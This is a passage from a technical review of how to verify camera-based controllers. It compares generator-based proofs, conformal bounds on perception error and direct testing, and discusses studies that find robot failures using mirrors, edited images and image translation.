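Δ depends on the closed loop as well as the generator, so a generator that is adequate for a stable system can be inadequate for an unstable one. Suppose the generated images add a new difference of at most e between the two paths at each step. If the loop neither shrinks nor amplifies existing differences, the paths are at most 20e apart after 20 steps. If it shrinks them by 10 per cent per step, the limit is about 9e, and if it amplifies them by 10 per cent per step, the limit is about 57e.

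### Training a generator to match actions

The November 2026 version of the paper drops the conformal bound and reports average errors instead. Geng and colleagues now state that their certificates hold only for the surrogate system. They leave transfer to the real system for future work and suggest that a statistical bound on path deviation could be one way to achieve it.

Their training objective has two parts. The first compares generated and original images pixel by pixel, giving more weight to pixels that matter to the controller. To find these pixels, they slide a small blank patch over each training image and record how much the controller's action changes. The second part, the action loss, penalises the squared difference between the controller's actions on the two images.

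The table gives average errors on held-out simulator images and the average deviation between paths from 20 starting states. The braking task uses images from CARLA. Actions range from 0 to 1 for CartPole and braking and from −1 to 1 for the other two tasks.

| Task | Measure | GAN | Deterministic, no action loss | Deterministic, with action loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Action error | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
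| | Path deviation (% of state range) | 5.49 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| MountainCar | Action error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.018 |
| | Path deviation | 3.52 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| Pendulum | Action error | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| | Path deviation | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Braking | Action error | 0.123 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| | Path deviation | 5.26 | 5.28 | 4.45 |

The MountainCar results show that pixel error can be misleading. Adding the action loss raised the images' mean squared error slightly, from 0.0023 to 0.0029, but it cut the action error to about a thirteenth of its previous value and made the paths almost identical.

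A small average action error does not guarantee similar paths either. In the braking task, the deterministic model without the action loss had about a fifth of the GAN's action error, yet its paths deviated just as much. An average does not show whether errors cancel out over a run or all push the car the same way. The braking comparison is only approximate, because at each step Geng and colleagues used the recorded CARLA frame with the nearest distance instead of rendering a new one.

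The comparison puts the GAN at a disadvantage. Its errors are averages over eight random latent draws, whereas a proof over its range needs only one latent value in the box that produces the right action. The Gym images also depend only on the state, so the latents have no variation to represent. Outdoors, where light and weather also affect the image, a deterministic generator would lose much of its advantage over the GAN.

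Geng and colleagues acknowledge that giving the action loss too much weight fits the generator to one controller rather than to the camera. At the highest weight tested, the CartPole images had more than eight times the pixel error of images from a generator trained without the action loss, and the actions were hardly more accurate than at the much lower weight they chose. A retrained controller may rely on parts of the image that the generator never learned to reproduce properly.

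### An allowance for actions

A safety proof can use a bound on the action error directly. Suppose that for every real frame taken at state s, the controller's action is within δ of its action on some generated image at s. The verifier then only has to widen the range of possible actions in each cell by δ at both ends, and the induction behind the transfer theorem works as before. The allowance for the braking command is a single number, whereas an allowance at each pixel of these 96×96 images would add 9,216 inputs.

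The braking equations show how large an error the proof could tolerate. The car decelerates at ku + a₀, where u is the braking command, k is between 8 and 10 m/s² and a₀ is a small constant deceleration. With k = 9, a command that is 0.025 too low throughout a two-second run puts the car about 0.4 metres farther forward, and one that is 0.123 too low, the GAN's average error, puts it about 2.1 metres farther forward. The car must stop within 3.5 metres of the vehicle ahead without hitting it, so the smaller error is probably tolerable, but the larger one moves the car by more than half of that distance.

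These are average errors, though, and δ must hold for every frame. A conformal bound could give a δ that holds for all frames in most runs. But a sample of action errors can miss the same kinds of cases as a sample of image distances.

### Bounds on perception error without a generator

Some controllers, including the one for the taxiing aircraft, first estimate the state and then apply a control law to the estimate. These controllers can be verified without a generator. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera and the perception network with a rule that the estimate equals the true value plus a bounded error. The verification uses no images, so there is no generator whose range could miss real frames.

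Perception is usually worse in some places than in others, so a single bound for all states would be looser than necessary where perception is good. The method therefore divides the states into regions and calculates a conformal bound for each, using the largest error in that region from each calibration run. The regions share an overall miss probability of 5 per cent, so by the union bound, every error in a new run stays within its region's limit with probability at least 95 per cent. With seven regions and equal shares, each region gets about 0.7 per cent, and a finite bound needs at least 139 calibration runs.

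A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions. It tries many random divisions, keeps the best half and recombines them, favouring divisions with small bounds in places the vehicle visits often or early in a run. This search could fit the regions too closely to the data, so the final bounds are calculated from separate runs.

They tested the method on simulated data from two systems. In Mountain Car, a network estimates the car's position from blurred 400×600 images. They collected 4,000 runs, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car turning a corner in a hallway, with a laser scanner instead of a camera. They used 1,000 of its 4,000 runs for the regions, 1,000 for the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The comparison method used bounds that vary with time instead of state.

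| | Mountain Car, by state | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by state | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 7 | – | 9 | – |
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Guaranteed distance from walls | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

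For each system, the table shows the version of each method that gave the smallest reachable sets. In Mountain Car, state-dependent bounds shrank the sets by about a fifth, but verification took five times as long. For the racing car, they barely changed the size of the sets, but the verifier could guarantee slightly more distance from the walls.

The perception network was not trained on blurred images, so Geng, Waite and colleagues describe the blur as a distribution shift. But the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs, so the bounds accounted for it. Heavier blur after calibration could invalidate the bounds.

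Dropping the generator also discards information about how errors arise. The verifier has to allow the error to jump from one end of its interval to the other between steps, even if a real camera's errors change slowly. The method also does not work for an end-to-end controller that turns pixels directly into a steering command, because it produces no estimate to compare with the true state.

### The case for testing directly

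Calibrating a path deviation requires running the real system with the controller under test. Geng, Waite and colleagues also collect perception errors while the final controller is driving. One could object, as with image distances scored over whole runs, that counting the failures in these runs would be simpler.

The Mountain Car results support this objection. The bounds were set using 1,500 runs, and the resulting guarantee allows up to 5 per cent of new runs to leave the reachable set. If all 1,500 runs had met the requirement, a direct binomial bound would put the failure rate at no more than 0.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, without requiring equations of motion or 256 hours of verification.

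The CartPole comparison by Geng and colleagues raises the same problem, because they used 100 direct runs per cell to judge the verifier. If the starting states were drawn at random and none of a cell's runs failed, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 3 per cent of starts in that cell lead to failure. This bound applies to a single cell, whereas the conformal bound on path deviation holds only on average over all starting states, so the runs that violate it could all start in the same small region.

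The method also cannot establish a failure rate below the calibration's miss probability, for example 5 per cent, however good the controller is. The proof does not apply to runs that break the error bound, so they cannot be counted as safe, even though some may be.

A proof can still be useful when a known part of the system changes. If engineers fit weaker brakes, they can update the braking strength in the equations and rerun the verifier, while direct testing would have to start over. The new proof holds only if errors at a given state stay the same and the car does not spend more time in states where they are large. Weaker brakes bring the car closer to the obstacle, so the second condition may fail.

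The reachable set also covers the whole run, so a single calculation can show how close the car comes to a wall and where it might be at each moment. Geng, Waite and colleagues cite methods that provide this without a proof, by estimating reachable sets directly from recorded runs instead of using equations of motion. They argue that using the known equations gives tighter sets, but their experiments compare only ways of bounding perception error.

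Much depends on what the team has to repeat after retraining the controller.

| What the team measured | What it must do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Distance between images | Rerun the verifier |
| Action error | Recompute the errors from stored frames, perhaps retrain the generator, and rerun the verifier |
| Perception error | Recompute the errors from stored frames and rerun the verifier |
| Path deviation | Drive again and rerun the verifier |
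| Share of failed runs | Drive again |

The first three measurements can reuse old frames because the new controller needs only a stored frame and its true state to produce a new action or estimate. This saves a lot of driving for a team that retrains every week. But the old statistical guarantee does not automatically carry over, because the new controller may take the vehicle to different places. Path deviation needs both new drives and a new proof. It makes the most sense for a controller that will stay fixed while other parts of the system change.

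### Trying failures on the real system

Failures found with a generator do not depend on coverage the way proofs do. If the controller fails in one generated scene, engineers can rebuild that scene and test whether the real system fails too, no matter how many other scenes the generator misses. If the real system does not fail, the false alarm has wasted only one trial. Generator precision therefore matters more than generator recall for finding failures.

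*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) gives a physical example, though its original scenes came from a simulator rather than a generative model. After mirrors in those scenes made robots fail more often, the study set up real mirrors around a Franka robot arm and tested two control policies, π0.5 and FastWAM, on four tasks, including stacking blocks and inserting a cylinder. Each policy made 40 attempts under each condition.

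| Policy | Success without mirrors | With an upright mirror | With a mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| FastWAM | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

On block stacking, both policies succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts without mirrors and in none with the mirrored tabletop. Each rate is based on 40 attempts, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance. The experiment confirms that a weakness found in simulation also exists on the real robot. It does not show that each failed simulated scene would fail again, because the real trials matched those scenes only in the kinds of mirror used.

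Generated images can also help choose which conditions to try. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar et al. used a generative model to edit ordinary robot camera images, changing parts of the surroundings. An anomaly detector fitted to the robot's policy then predicted how often the robot would succeed. In more than 500 hardware trials under twelve altered conditions, the predicted and real success rates differed by less than 0.19 on average. That error is too large for a safety figure, since a predicted 90 per cent could easily be 71 per cent in reality, but it is small enough to help identify the worst conditions. Further training on data collected in conditions predicted to be difficult improved baseline performance two- to sevenfold.

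*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to detect failures on a two-armed robot instead of searching for them in generated scenes. The model works with compressed image features and raises an alarm when its predictions become highly uncertain. These alarms could complement a safety proof by flagging unfamiliar situations, but the method does not test whether failures in generated images carry over to real ones.

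Some failures in synthetic scenes happen only because the images look artificial. In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, Amini and Nejati (2024) studied this with image translators, networks that restyle simulator images to resemble a driving network's training images. They tested four lane-keeping networks on 100 random roads in the BeamNG simulator, with and without translation. With their own translator, the average number of times the car left its lane fell by 24 to 40 per cent, depending on the network.

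They summarise the result as a reduction of up to 80 per cent in the frequency and severity of failures, but the number of lane departures never fell by that much. The 80 per cent figure matches the increase in the average margin between the car and the edge of the lane, which rose from 1.18 to 2.13 for one network.

The "real" lane-keeping images in this study are synthetic images from the Udacity Jungle dataset, which Amini and Nejati chose because driving researchers often use it and its images closely resemble real ones. The translator therefore made one kind of synthetic image look more like another. Only their object-detection test used real photographs, and the detector scored 0.014 out of 1 even on those, which is too low for the comparison to mean much.

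Amini and Nejati treat the extra failures without translation as errors caused by the mismatch between training and test images. This is plausible because the networks also steered less accurately on untranslated simulator images, and translation closed 57 per cent of that gap. But a translator can also remove a detail that would cause a genuine failure, such as a faded lane marking. They checked for this indirectly by measuring the test images' variety and the number of clusters in the networks' internal responses, and these measures mostly changed little. Driving a real car on some of the roads where translation made the failures disappear would check this directly.
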